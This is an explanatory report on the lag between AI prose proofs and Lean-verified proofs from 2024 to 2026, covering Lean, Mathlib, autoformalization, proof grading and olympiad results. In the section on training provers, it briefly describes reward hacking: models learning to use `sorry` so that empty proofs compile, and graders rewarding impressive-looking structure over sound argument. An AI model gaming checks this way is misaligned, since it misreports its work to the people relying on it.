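# The lag between informal and formal AI mathematics, 2024 to 2026

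## Informal proof, formal proof and four ways to measure the lag

AI systems can write a mathematical proof in two forms. An informal proof is an argument in ordinary mathematical prose, as in textbooks and journals, and a person or another AI model has to read it and judge whether it is right. A formal proof is code in a programming language made for mathematics, and a computer checks every step. The software for writing and checking formal proofs is called a proof assistant, and most AI work on formal proofs uses Lean.

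Informal and formal ability have not grown at the same speed. In 2024 AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes its proofs in Lean, reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly six-problem, 42-point contest for school students. By November 2026 three mathematicians, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, wrote in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that AI models could verify extremely deep results in Lean with almost no human help. People disagree about how far formal ability trailed informal ability in between, and whether it still does, partly because they measure the lag in different ways.

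### One claim, proved in prose and in Lean

The sum of two even whole numbers is even, and the prose proof fits in one sentence. If m = s + s and n = t + t, then m + n = (s + t) + (s + t), which is a whole number added to itself and therefore even. A reader fills in the missing steps without noticing, for instance that the order of addition does not matter.

In Lean the claim and its proof are separate pieces of code. This is the claim, adapted from a beginners' tutorial by ZIB (2024), a research institute in Berlin:

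```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_even (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  sorry
```

The word `theorem` opens the declaration, and `sum_even` is its name. `(m n : ℤ)` introduces two integers. `(hm : Even m)` is the assumption that m is even, labelled `hm` so that the proof can refer to it, and `hn` labels the same assumption about n. The colon at the end of that line separates the assumptions from the conclusion, `Even (m + n)`. Together, these parts make up the formal statement. The proof goes after `:=`, where for now there is only the placeholder `sorry`.

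Five lines can take the place of `sorry`:

```lean
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hn
  use s + t
  rw [hs, ht]
  ring
```

Lean's library defines a number as even when it equals r + r for some r. The first line takes this r from the assumption that m is even, names it s, and labels the fact m = s + s as `hs`. The next line does the same for n, using the name t. Then `use s + t` proposes s + t as the number that gives m + n when added to itself. The command `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces m and n with their doubled forms. That leaves s + s + (t + t) = s + t + (s + t), which `ring` proves by the ordinary laws of arithmetic. The proof follows the prose argument, except that reordering the terms is now a separate step.

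In Lean, commands such as `use` and `ring` are called tactics. The editor displays the assumptions and the remaining goal, and each tactic changes the goal until nothing is left to prove. The slides in *Lean* compare the display to a game board and the tactics to moves.

A statement can have many proofs. In ZIB's tutorial, a search command finds a one-line proof from facts already in the library. A reader who only wants to know whether the claim is true can ignore which proof the file contains, but needs to read the statement and look up its definitions. The Lean textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* defines a as even when a = 2 * b for some b, while the library uses a = r + r. These definitions are equivalent, but a mistake in one would leave a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

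### The kernel, Mathlib and "sorry"

Tactics are programs, some of them elaborate, so they can have bugs. Lean therefore has tactics build a fully explicit proof in a low-level logical language, and a small part of the software, the kernel, checks that proof independently. A buggy tactic may fail to find a proof, but it cannot make the kernel accept a bad one. Kernels can have bugs too, so developers have written several independent ones in different programming languages. A disagreement between two kernels exposes errors that neither would catch alone (Lean, 2026). Checking is also fast. In the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, a speed comparison, the fastest kernel checks Lean's entire main library, 112 million lines in exported form, in 63 seconds.

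That library is Mathlib, a shared collection of definitions and proved theorems. According to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), it has over two million lines of code and covers most of undergraduate mathematics and a good part of graduate-level mathematics. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang) counts 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated, and 770 contributors. Sixty people review new material, and 28 of them can accept it. Human review matters because the kernel does not check whether a definition is sensible. Mathlib's coverage also affects the lag. A proof in a well-covered field can use existing material, as the proof above used `Even`, but in a thinly covered field a person or an AI system has to build the definitions before the proof can begin.

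A Lean file can compile without proving all its theorems, because the placeholder `sorry` can stand in for a missing proof. Lean issues a warning and carries on as if the theorem were true. Mathematicians find this useful because they can outline a long argument and fill the gaps later. However, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that the editor shows its usual marks of success for a finished theorem even if it relies on an unfinished one elsewhere. The command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem takes for granted, including `sorryAx` if there is a hidden gap.

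### Autoformalization

Writing formal proofs by hand is slow. The formalization of the four color theorem took nearly five years and that of Kepler's conjecture more than ten (Weng, Du and colleagues, 2025, *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models*). In autoformalization, an AI model translates informal mathematics into formal language, either a statement alone or a whole proof.

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) reports that most research has gone into translating statements. The model gets a claim in prose and returns a formal statement, such as the first block of code above without its last line. The kernel cannot check statement fidelity, which is whether the code means the same as the prose. The instructions for the translating model in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) list a wrong or empty statement as the most common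 failure. People catch such failures by reading the code, and learning to read Lean takes far less time than learning to write it. Taylor, a working mathematician with little programming experience, needed roughly ten hours of classes before checking AI-written formalizations of research papers with confidence. In what Taylor calls semi-autoformalization, a person guides the definitions and statements while the model writes the rest.

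Translating a whole proof into Lean can mean writing any Lean proof of the right statement, or writing one that follows the original argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example in which a chatbot did the first but not the second. They gave it a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and a faulty proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They told the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, but it found the right factors and returned a correct proof that compiled.

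The repaired proof establishes the theorem, but the compiled file doesn't show that the written argument was wrong. A mathematician who only needs the theorem can use the repaired proof. Guo and colleagues, however, built LeanSide to check undergraduates' proofs through Lean, and for them silent repair is a fault because a student would never find out which step had failed.

### How people and models grade prose

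A kernel can't check a proof written in prose. In olympiad marking, a grader scores each solution from 0 to 7 under a scheme that assigns points to particular steps. Careful studies use several graders. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level proofs, 48 experts graded within their own fields. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The work took more than 1,000 hours.

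Experts still differ when they mark the same proof. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to the 2025 US olympiad and had two experts mark each of 48 scripts. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. Subtle planted errors may make these scripts harder to mark than ordinary ones, and it is easier to agree on whether a proof is right or wrong than on a mark out of seven.

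Models do much of the grading because experts are expensive. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave models a correct solution for comparison and asked for a mark, counting 6 or 7 as a pass. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human verdict on 84 to 86% of 200 solutions, but a grader that failed every solution would have agreed on 71.5%. On the full set of 1,000 solutions, Grayzel also tried passing a proof only when three cheaper models all passed it. Humans had failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed this test. The test also rejected 22% of the proofs that humans had passed, compared with 9% under a majority vote. Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, use a stricter rule and accept a solution only if none of eight model reviews finds a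 substantive error.

Some of the grading mistakes have a recognizable cause. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examines 50 solutions for which its model grader's mark differed from the human mark by two points or more. When the grader marked too high, it had typically rewarded solutions for resembling the marking scheme or using sophisticated techniques, even when their central claims were false. When it marked too low, it had, for example, counted one flaw twice or demanded justification for trivial steps.

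When an automatic grader scores some proofs too high and others too low, the errors partly cancel over many proofs. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's average scores for 14 models had a correlation of at least 0.93 with human averages. The paper still recommends additional human checking when an individual result must be accurate. A model grader is therefore good enough to rank AI systems but a poor basis for believing a particular theorem.

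### Why a checker can train a prover

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This requires a score that is easy to compute and hard to cheat, which Lean provides. The model proposes a proof, and the reward depends on whether Lean's kernel accepts it, so no expert or answer key is needed. Trainers do have to reject `sorry`, which lets an empty proof compile, or the model would soon learn to use it. The drawback is that the reward is all or nothing, so a proof one step short of complete earns no more than nonsense.

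A model grader usually has to supply the reward for proofs written in prose. It can give partial credit, but training also reinforces its mistakes, so a system trained against it for long enough may learn to produce impressive-looking structure along with sound arguments, or in place of them.

### Four measures of the lag

The lag is how far formal ability trails informal ability, and there are four ways to put a number on it.

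There are four ways to measure the lag. The first is by date, as the time between a prose system first reaching some level, such as a given IMO score, and a formal system first reaching it. This number is negative if the formal system got there first. The second is by added time or cost, as the extra hours or dollars needed to turn a finished prose proof into a formal one that the kernel accepts. The third is by the share of all AI-produced results that have a formal proof, where a smaller share means a larger lag. The fourth is by success rate, as the gap between the percentage of problems that a prose system solves and the percentage that a formal system solves on the same set.

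Suppose a laboratory has one system that writes prose and another that writes Lean. Every number in this table is invented.

| Measure | Prose system | Lean system | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of first reaching 35 points at the IMO | July, year 1 | July, year 1 | None |
| Success rate on the same 100 problems | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Time per proof | 1 hour to write | 30 more hours to formalize | 30 hours |
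| Share of 200 new results checked | 200 announced | 30 formalized | 85% unchecked |

The two systems are level by date, but a mathematician who wanted a checked version of a new result would wait more than a day for it, and most of the laboratory's results have no checked version. The date measure is also coarse, because the IMO takes place once a year and two systems eleven months apart in ability could tie.

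The measured success rate depends on who did the grading. If a model graded the prose system's answers and one in ten of the answers it passed was wrong, the system's true success rate would be 72% rather than 80%, and its lead over the Lean system would shrink from ten points to two. The Lean system's 70% needs no such correction, provided the formal statements state the problems correctly.

Safety researchers care about the lag because nobody has to trust the author of a checked output. The Lean Language Reference, Lean's manual, puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as possibly malicious code and describes how to check them anyway.

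## Three views of the lag

People who follow AI mathematics hold three main views of the lag. On the prose-first view, AI systems learn to reason in ordinary language and formal proof trails behind. On the catch-up view, formal proof has drawn level or nearly so, because a proof checker provides very good training feedback and because writing Lean is a form of programming. On the meaning view, AI can now find proofs that the checker accepts, and the hard part is now making sure statements and definitions mean what they should. The views overlap. Some mathematicians who hold the meaning view accept most of what the catch-up camp reports about speed, but think speed is the wrong thing to measure.

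### The prose-first view

Google DeepMind built AlphaProof, a formal prover, and a year later reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad without it. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that in 2024 experts had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean and translate the proofs back, and the systems ran for two to three days. In 2025 a version of DeepMind's Gemini model wrote its proofs in prose directly from the official problems, within the contest's time limit.

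OpenAI reached the same score that summer, also in prose. About two months earlier, the olympiad's organizers had invited the company to take part in a Lean version. It declined because it was focused on "general reasoning in natural language without the constraints of Lean", according to Noam Brown of OpenAI, whom Willison quotes in a blog post.

Brown's reason is that a model that reasons in prose can use the same ability on questions nobody has formalized, which is most questions. The two decisions show where leading laboratories expected the fastest progress in 2025, but they are weaker evidence that formal proof is inherently harder. Luong and Lockhart add that DeepMind was still developing AlphaProof and expected future agents to combine fluent prose with formal checking.

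A shortage of data is one of several mechanisms that could keep prose ahead. There is far less Lean to learn from than prose, or even ordinary code. In an interview with Turing Post, Carina Hong of Axiom, a startup that builds formal provers, discussed the scarcity of Lean data compared with Python and what the interview calls the "chicken and egg" problem of autoformalization. Training a model to translate prose into Lean requires matched pairs of the two, and the easiest way to produce those pairs is with a model that can already translate.

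A proof checker also requires steps that a human reader accepts without proof. Patrick Shafto, who runs a mathematics program at DARPA, the US defense research agency, gives an example in the slides *Autoformalization and the future of math and science* (2026). One theorem depended on 39 definitions and lemmas, but the whole paper it came from stated only 19. The paper omitted material considered unnecessary for its readers, and somebody had to add it back.

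Sometimes a formal proof needs a whole theory that the library lacks. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) gave AI agents 341 formalization tasks from 24 advanced sources. Each task came with an informal proof and a formal statement written and audited by mathematicians with Lean experience, so the agent did not have to find an argument or write the target statement. It had to build the definitions, intermediate lemmas and other material that Mathlib lacked, and success depended more on this work than on the field of mathematics. The same tasks also tended to be hard for different models. This is good evidence that part of the lag comes from gaps in the libraries, which should matter less as the libraries grow.

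A prose system can start from the question as asked, but a Lean prover cannot begin its search until someone has written a formal statement. Questions of the form "find all n such that..." are especially awkward because the formal theorem normally has to contain the answer before the proof can start.

Events of February 2026 fit this view fairly well. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) describes two of them. Eleven mathematicians posted ten problems from their own research, which they had solved in unpublished proofs of about five pages, and a DeepMind system called Aletheia produced correct prose solutions to six. In the same weeks Gauss, an agent built by the startup Math, Inc., completed a formal proof of a sphere-packing theorem from 2016, building on almost two years of human planning. So prose systems were solving problems with no published answer while the formal system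 was checking a known proof. The contrast did not last long. Math, Inc. next turned to the related theorem in 24 dimensions, and one of its researchers told Scientific American that Gauss produced about 120,000 lines of Lean from the paper alone.

If the prose-first view is right, prose systems should reach each new level of difficulty first, and formal proofs should keep coming later even in fields that Mathlib covers well. A series of hard theorems proved in Lean before they had any prose proof would be strong evidence against this view.

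A bolder version of this view is that prose proofs hardly need formal checking. An predicted in *Forward looking* that by the end of 2026 AI systems would both write and verify research-level proofs better than the median professional mathematician, and explicitly left Lean out of the forecast. If models could verify prose that well, formal proof could lag without much practical loss. The prediction about verifying looks less likely to hold than the one about writing, because model graders still pass faulty proofs and mark down sound ones. Nature reported in 2026 that researchers consider translating a proof into Lean safer than having a language model check the prose.

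### The catch-up view

Christian Szegedy, then at Google, made the case for this view before there were systems that could test it. His paper *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argued that learning to translate mathematics into checkable code was a promising way for AI to learn general reasoning. He treated formalization as a kind of programming, because a proof script is a program that passes steps to a kernel.

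A fuller draft under the same title, Szegedy (2019), argues that reasoning and translation had to develop together. A system trained only on formal mathematics would need a huge stock of formal statements to practice on, and hardly any existed. If it invented its own statements, it might develop concepts that people could not decipher. People would also have to formalize each new field by hand before the system could work in it. A system trained only to translate would get no signal when its code compiled but meant the wrong thing.

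Combining translation with proving offers a partial solution. A model might turn one textbook sentence into ten candidate formal statements, which a prover then tries to prove. Many mistranslations are false, so the prover refutes them or gets stuck. A candidate that it can prove, and that is not trivially true, is more likely to be a faithful translation, and is paired with the original sentence as new training data. Better reasoning then lets the system fill larger gaps in written arguments, and better translation gives the prover more statements to work on.

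Szegedy saw that if the test for a good translation is too weak, the system trains on its own mistranslations and produces worse ones. Holders of the meaning view have a similar worry now.

Szegedy forecast that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning within a decade, and thought the best chance lay in first creating a superhuman mathematician through autoformalization. His forecast has held up better than his proposed way of getting there. He expected direct translation from prose to code to be brittle and unlikely to work, and proposed a system that would read images of pages and search for theorems resembling them. In 2026 ordinary coding agents do the direct translation. Models also became strong at olympiad mathematics in prose before they could formalize research papers, the opposite of the order he expected.

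Szegedy's later statements put more weight on trust. A summary of his interview with TWIML AI, *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), contrasts the error-prone informal reasoning of language models with provably correct formal reasoning, which also creates verifiable data for training stronger models. By May 2026 he had joined Math, Inc. and, according to the episode notes of The Information Bottleneck's *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math* (2026), wanted Lean as a checkable layer underneath all reasoning. The notes also mention a bet with the AI researcher François Chollet that AI would reach the level of a superhuman mathematician by 2026. The outcome of that bet is poor evidence about the lag, because a system that works entirely in prose could win it for Szegedy.

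The main mechanism is the checker, Lean's kernel, which supplies a reward for training and makes unlimited search safe. Suppose a model grader wrongly passes 5% of faulty prose proofs, and a system that cannot solve a problem submits 100 faulty attempts. If the grader's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one faulty proof passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. More attempts at a prose proof therefore produce more convincing mistakes as well as more correct proofs. In Lean, the system can make a million attempts and keep whichever one the kernel accepts, provided the formal statement is right.

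Another mechanism is that Lean is code, and the companies that train general models have put enormous effort into coding. In *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026), the mathematician Scott Armstrong writes that formalizing research-level mathematics went from possible to easy in six months, and that he had not expected to be formalizing his own papers by the end of the year. He uses commercial coding agents on ordinary subscriptions and instruction files that he has published. A strong model manages the project, and a cheap one writes much of the Lean and gets about 80% of its share right. Better models repair the rest.

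Liehr and colleagues noticed the same shift while using AI to formalize their own papers. When they began in February and March 2026, they had to design special workflows, but by November these were largely unnecessary. General agents would not have made those workflows obsolete so quickly if formal ability depended mainly on specialized provers.

Armstrong's method also shows how an informal plan guides a formal proof. The agents first compare several written proofs of a theorem and choose the one that looks easiest to formalize. They write an outline, then a map of which statements depend on which. The most important statements go into Lean early, and Armstrong freezes them so that an agent stuck on one cannot change it into something easier to prove. Many agents can then work on the remaining pieces at once. Armstrong and his collaborators formalized several long proofs this way in two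 or three weeks.

An agent that needs a written proof to follow can nearly close the gap with informal mathematics but will rarely get ahead of it. Other systems combine informal and formal reasoning from the start, and Avigad notes that many of them move back and forth between informal ideas and results from the proof checker. For those systems, it is hard to say whether informal or formal mathematics is ahead.

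Investors have backed the catch-up view heavily. According to Asher (2026), *Formalize everything, now!*, the startup Harmonic raised $75 million in 2024 and $120 million a year later, and Axiom raised $200 million in March 2026. In Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About to Change Math*, Harmonic's founders explain that people who become very good at mathematics tend to be good at other quantitative subjects, and that they expect something similar of machines. Part of Axiom's case, in the interview *Scaling Past Informal AI*, is that verified AI opens up collaboration, since people can build on work without having to trust whoever produced it.

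These companies sell formal proof, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence, and their favorite figures also need careful interpretation. Lichtman (2026) said in *Scaling up autoformalization* that Gauss had increased its code generation a thousandfold in a year. But more lines of code are a burden as much as an achievement. When Math, Inc. (2026) used Gauss to tidy its own sphere-packing proof, the code shrank from 500,000 lines at its peak to about 200,000. Reports from mathematicians like Armstrong, who have no prover to sell, are stronger evidence.

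If the catch-up view is right, formalizing a finished proof should keep getting faster and cheaper as general coding models improve, until new results routinely come with a formal proof. The view would be doubtful if the best agents still got stuck for weeks on research papers, even when given the written proof. A low share of formally checked results would be weaker evidence against it, because a laboratory may be able to formalize its results but choose not to.

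### The meaning view

In October 2026 seven mathematicians and Lean experts published *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, a joint statement about the rush to formalize (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They begin by granting the catch-up camp's main point, that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a long project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, made a similar concession when introducing Taylor's essay on formalizing one's own papers. He suspected that he would not have believed such an account of 2026 if he had read it in 2024.

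They object that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. When Anthropic's Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, Buzzard praised the result and carried on with his own project. Nobody seriously doubted the theorem, so confirming it added little. They want formal mathematics that people can generalize, connect to other fields and build on, and they doubt that Claude's code will make this possible.

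They do give correctness some weight. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, came with a prose proof that they call mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean proof left little doubt about the result. They also praise some AI results, such as Anthropic's work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because other mathematicians understood and built on them.

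Their most instructive case is sphere packing, because people tried to reuse the AI's code. The project began in March 2024, when Sidharth Hariharan, then a student, and Maryna Viazovska, who had proved the theorem, set out to formalize her solution and the mathematics around it (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026, *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*). Math, Inc. contributed to the project in November 2025, then went quiet and finished the proof with Gauss a few months later. Hariharan told Scientific American, "AI is disruptive." Avigad called the formalization on its own "close to worthless", since the theorem was never in doubt. The team had wanted to understand the proof better and build libraries for later work. Its leaders feared that nobody would have a reason to clean up the code if the company declared the project done.

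Math, Inc. promised in March to help keep the code usable. Avigad and colleagues reported that by October the team had found cleaning it up to be more work than it was worth. The team threw it away and started again, with plenty of AI help. The code failed this test of its usefulness, though the test covers only one project and an early 2026 system.

Seewoo Lee's *(auto)formalization, but why* (2026) gives examples of what a usable formalization offers. Lee, a member of the sphere-packing team, describes an earlier formalized theorem with an upper bound of 2K¹². Someone later improved the bound to K¹¹ by changing one constant in the proof from 1/9 to 1/8, and with the formal proof in place, formalizing the stronger result looked quite easy. The sphere-packing team also found a more direct argument for one technical step because the published one would have taken so long to formalize. *Formalisation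 as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), by the Mathlib maintainer Filippo Nuccio, goes further and treats understanding itself as what formalizers produce. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true arguably needs none of this.

The meaning view also holds that that person does need the formal statement to be faithful. Avigad and colleagues found that many of the paired prose and Lean proofs in OpenAI's large October release diverged "in subtle or significant ways". The kernel cannot catch such mismatches, so *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) relies on the author to prevent them. The software formalizes an author's own paper, but it stops and asks whenever a statement has more than one reading, and it leaves to the author every decision that could change what the paper claims.

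As proof search gets faster, this remaining work becomes a larger share of the total. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a formalization takes 100 hours of proof-writing and 5 hours of reading statements and definitions, so reading is about 5% of the work. If agents cut the proof-writing to 1 hour, reading becomes 83% of the work. Reading is also harder to hand over to agents because it has no automatic test of success.

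Bastounis and colleagues argue that faithful translation of mathematical prose is limited in principle. It requires resolving ambiguities, which they show is harder in general than the halting problem, a task that no program can solve in every case. This is a worst-case result, so it does not establish how often translation goes wrong on ordinary papers, where authors mostly try to avoid ambiguity and a model can ask for clarification.

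Recent experience gives some reason to think the problem will shrink. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, reported that Meta's May 2026 attempt to formalize 26 textbooks was full of errors, but that by November independent experts were satisfied with Axiom's much more ambitious formalizations. One of the experts it quotes, Johan Commelin, co-wrote the October statement.

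If the meaning view is right, the errors that experts find in AI formalizations should be mostly in statements and definitions, and should persist after proof-writing becomes routine. Human teams should also keep rewriting AI-made libraries before using them. The view would be much weaker if mathematicians began to build on these libraries without rewriting them, or if AI-written definitions passed expert review as often as human-written ones.

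### Where the views could fail

Five disputed points bear on these views:

- **Who reached each level first.** Formal systems that tied with prose systems or beat them would hurt the prose-first view. A long prose lead would hurt Szegedy's original argument, in which formal training was the way to strong reasoning, but would leave room for formal proof to catch up later.
- **How long translation takes.** If a finished proof takes hours or days to formalize, the prose-first view may still be right about dates but matters much less in practice. If it takes weeks of expert help, the catch-up view is premature.
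- **How much AI mathematics has been checked.** A small share would hurt the catch-up view, although missing proofs can reflect a lack of interest as well as a lack of ability.
- **What a check certifies.** Frequent mismatches between prose and code would make the catch-up view's successes look better than they are. If careful readers rarely found any, the meaning view would have to rest on the value of libraries and understanding alone.
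- **Whether the skill carries over to safety proofs.** The catch-up camp has most to lose here, since Szegedy and Harmonic's founders both expect mathematical ability to spread to other fields. The meaning view is also at risk. If its holders are right, saying exactly what "safe" means should be harder than proving it, and a safety proof whose specification turned out to be the easy part would count against them.

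## Which kind of system reached each olympiad level first, 2024 to 2026

Contests give the best dates for the lag because both prose and formal systems attempted them between 2024 and 2026. The problems are also new each year, so a model cannot have trained on their solutions. The scores still need careful interpretation because some entrants had people rewrite the problems as code beforehand or let their systems run for days, and some chose their own graders.

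### IMO 2024: a silver in Lean

In July 2024, DeepMind tested two formal systems on that year's olympiad. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof, which works in Lean, solved two algebra problems and a number theory problem. AlphaGeometry 2, which uses its own formal language, solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems. The four solutions each earned the full seven points, for a total of 28, one short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem of the olympiad, which only five contestants solved. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, marked the solutions under the olympiad's rules.

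*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that no AI system had performed at the level of any olympiad medal before AlphaProof.

People had written far too little Lean to train AlphaProof on, so DeepMind tuned a version of its Gemini model to translate prose problems into formal statements. DeepMind gave this translator about a million prose problems, and because each can yield several formal statements, AlphaProof ended up practicing on millions. The accuracy of the translations hardly matters at this stage. If the translator drops a condition, the result is a different problem and may be false, but AlphaProof still learns something by proving or disproving it. In the main training run, AlphaProof tried to disprove a statement about half the time.

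The proof search treats Lean as a game in which tactics are the moves. A three-billion-parameter neural network, small compared with the models behind chatbots, proposes tactics for each position and estimates how promising the position is. Lean runs each tactic and returns either a new position or an error. The search concentrates on the branches that look best, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in chess and Go.

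Unlike a chess move, a proof tactic can split a goal into several parts that all need proofs. Induction, for example, leaves a base case and an induction step. The reading notes in *AlphaProof Paper* explain that AlphaProof scores such a split by its hardest part, so an easy base case cannot make up for a hopeless induction step.

AlphaProof's network learns from every complete proof that Lean accepts. In the training settings that Hubert and colleagues published, a new problem gets 250 passes of the search, and each failure raises that number by 17%, up to a cap of 16,000. After 27 failures, a problem gets the maximum, which is 64 times the original number. Problems that AlphaProof already proves reliably get almost no passes.

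For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained during the contest. It generated variations of the target problem, such as the same claim restricted to rational numbers, and ran the whole training loop on them until it could prove the original. This turned a network with general olympiad skills into one specialized in a single problem. The extra training is a large part of why the computing took days.

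People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. That gave AlphaProof some help, but less than it might seem, because three of the four solved problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. In a discussion on the Lean community's chat, Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a member of the AlphaProof team, confirmed that the system received the first problem in roughly this form:

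```lean
theorem imo_2024_p1 :
    {α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n →
      (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋} = _ := by
  sorry
```

A person wrote the part in curly brackets, which is the set of all real numbers α that meet a divisibility condition. For every positive whole number n, if you round down each of α, 2α and so on up to nα, the sum of the results must be divisible by n. The underscore stands for the answer, which AlphaProof had to supply along with the proof. The correct answer is the set of even integers.

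According to a participant in the discussion, who cited Gowers's comments, the system found the answer by generating many candidates and ruling out most of them with easy counterexamples. "All integers" is a natural wrong guess, but it fails because α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is not divisible by 2.

There is also good evidence that AlphaProof did not work by translating a prose argument. Wieser said that it searches in the formal language, and the style of the proofs fits this. The mathematician Floris van Doorn noticed that the proof of the second problem starts an induction on the number 12 but proves everything substantial in the base case, leaving a trivial induction step, which is an unlikely way for a person to plan a proof. Kim Morrison, another participant, thought the odd style suggested that the system had learned far more from interacting with Lean than from reading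 human proofs.

Hubert and colleagues also ran AlphaProof on past olympiad problems with different amounts of computing, and broke down its success by subject. They measured computing in TPU-minutes, TPU-hours and TPU-days, where a TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

| Computing per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
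| 50 TPU-days, with training on variants | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days, with training on variants | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

Computing increases 360,000-fold from the top row to the bottom. The success rate roughly doubles in number theory but rises only nine percentage points in combinatorics, to about one in five, so AlphaProof's failure on two combinatorics problems in 2024 was not due to chance.

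Part of the trouble is that combinatorics is hard to write in Lean. One of the Lean experts who had annotated AlphaProof's proofs said that people also find both the problems and the solutions hard to formalize. Another participant asked why a computer could not simulate the games that many of these problems describe. Wieser answered that simulation can suggest a winning strategy, but proves that it wins only if it covers every possible strategy of the opponent.

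### AlphaGeometry 2 and the prose models of 2024

Olympiad geometry suits a different method, because much of it follows from a short list of facts about angles, lengths and circles. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes problems written in its own small language. A symbolic engine uses fixed rules to derive everything that follows from the given facts. If the desired conclusion is not among the results, a language model proposes an extra point for the diagram, and the engine tries again.

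The system solved the 2024 geometry problem by adding a point E such that angle AEB is a right angle. This created several pairs of similar triangles, which led to the conclusion. The system finished 19 seconds after it received the formal version of the problem.

Chervonyi and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry 2 on every olympiad geometry problem from 2000 to 2024. It solved 84% of them, up from 54% for the previous version. Its language can express 88% of the problems, and it solved nearly all of those. The ones it cannot express include problems on three-dimensional geometry and inequalities. The new version has a more expressive language, a better model and a faster engine. The engine's computing time on 25 test problems fell from about 20 minutes to under four seconds.

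They also tried replacing the human translator with Gemini, which translated 33 of the 44 expressible problems, with almost no mistakes on the easier ones. A fully automatic version would therefore have lost a quarter of the problems before the search began. In 2024 a formal system still needed people to translate problems, even in a subject with a very simple formal language.

The two systems also needed more time than contestants, who have nine hours for all six problems. They solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others. Kevin Buzzard joked in the Lean discussion that the students would also have solved far more problems in three days, then congratulated the team on a result well beyond anything before it.

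Prose models do not seem to have been close that summer. DeepMind also tried a prose system based on Gemini on the same six problems, but said only that the results "showed great promise". If the system had scored near 28, DeepMind would probably have announced it. In Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, one speaker recalls that companies releasing models in 2024 still reported scores on grade-school problems as a standard test. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that even on the US olympiad in March 2025, no prose model did well at first. Formal systems therefore reached medal level first, and their lead lasted most of a year.

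### IMO 2025: the same five problems in both forms

Prose systems caught up with formal ones in July 2025. At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved the first five of the six problems and scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold.

OpenAI ran its model under the contestants' rules. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* includes a post in which OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei listed them: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, the official problem statements as input, and proofs in natural language. Three former olympiad medalists graded the proofs, according to *OpenAI claiming gold medal results*, a discussion among Lean users that Jiang (2025) started. Willison noted that the olympiad's own coordinators, who mark the contestants' scripts, graded Gemini's proofs.

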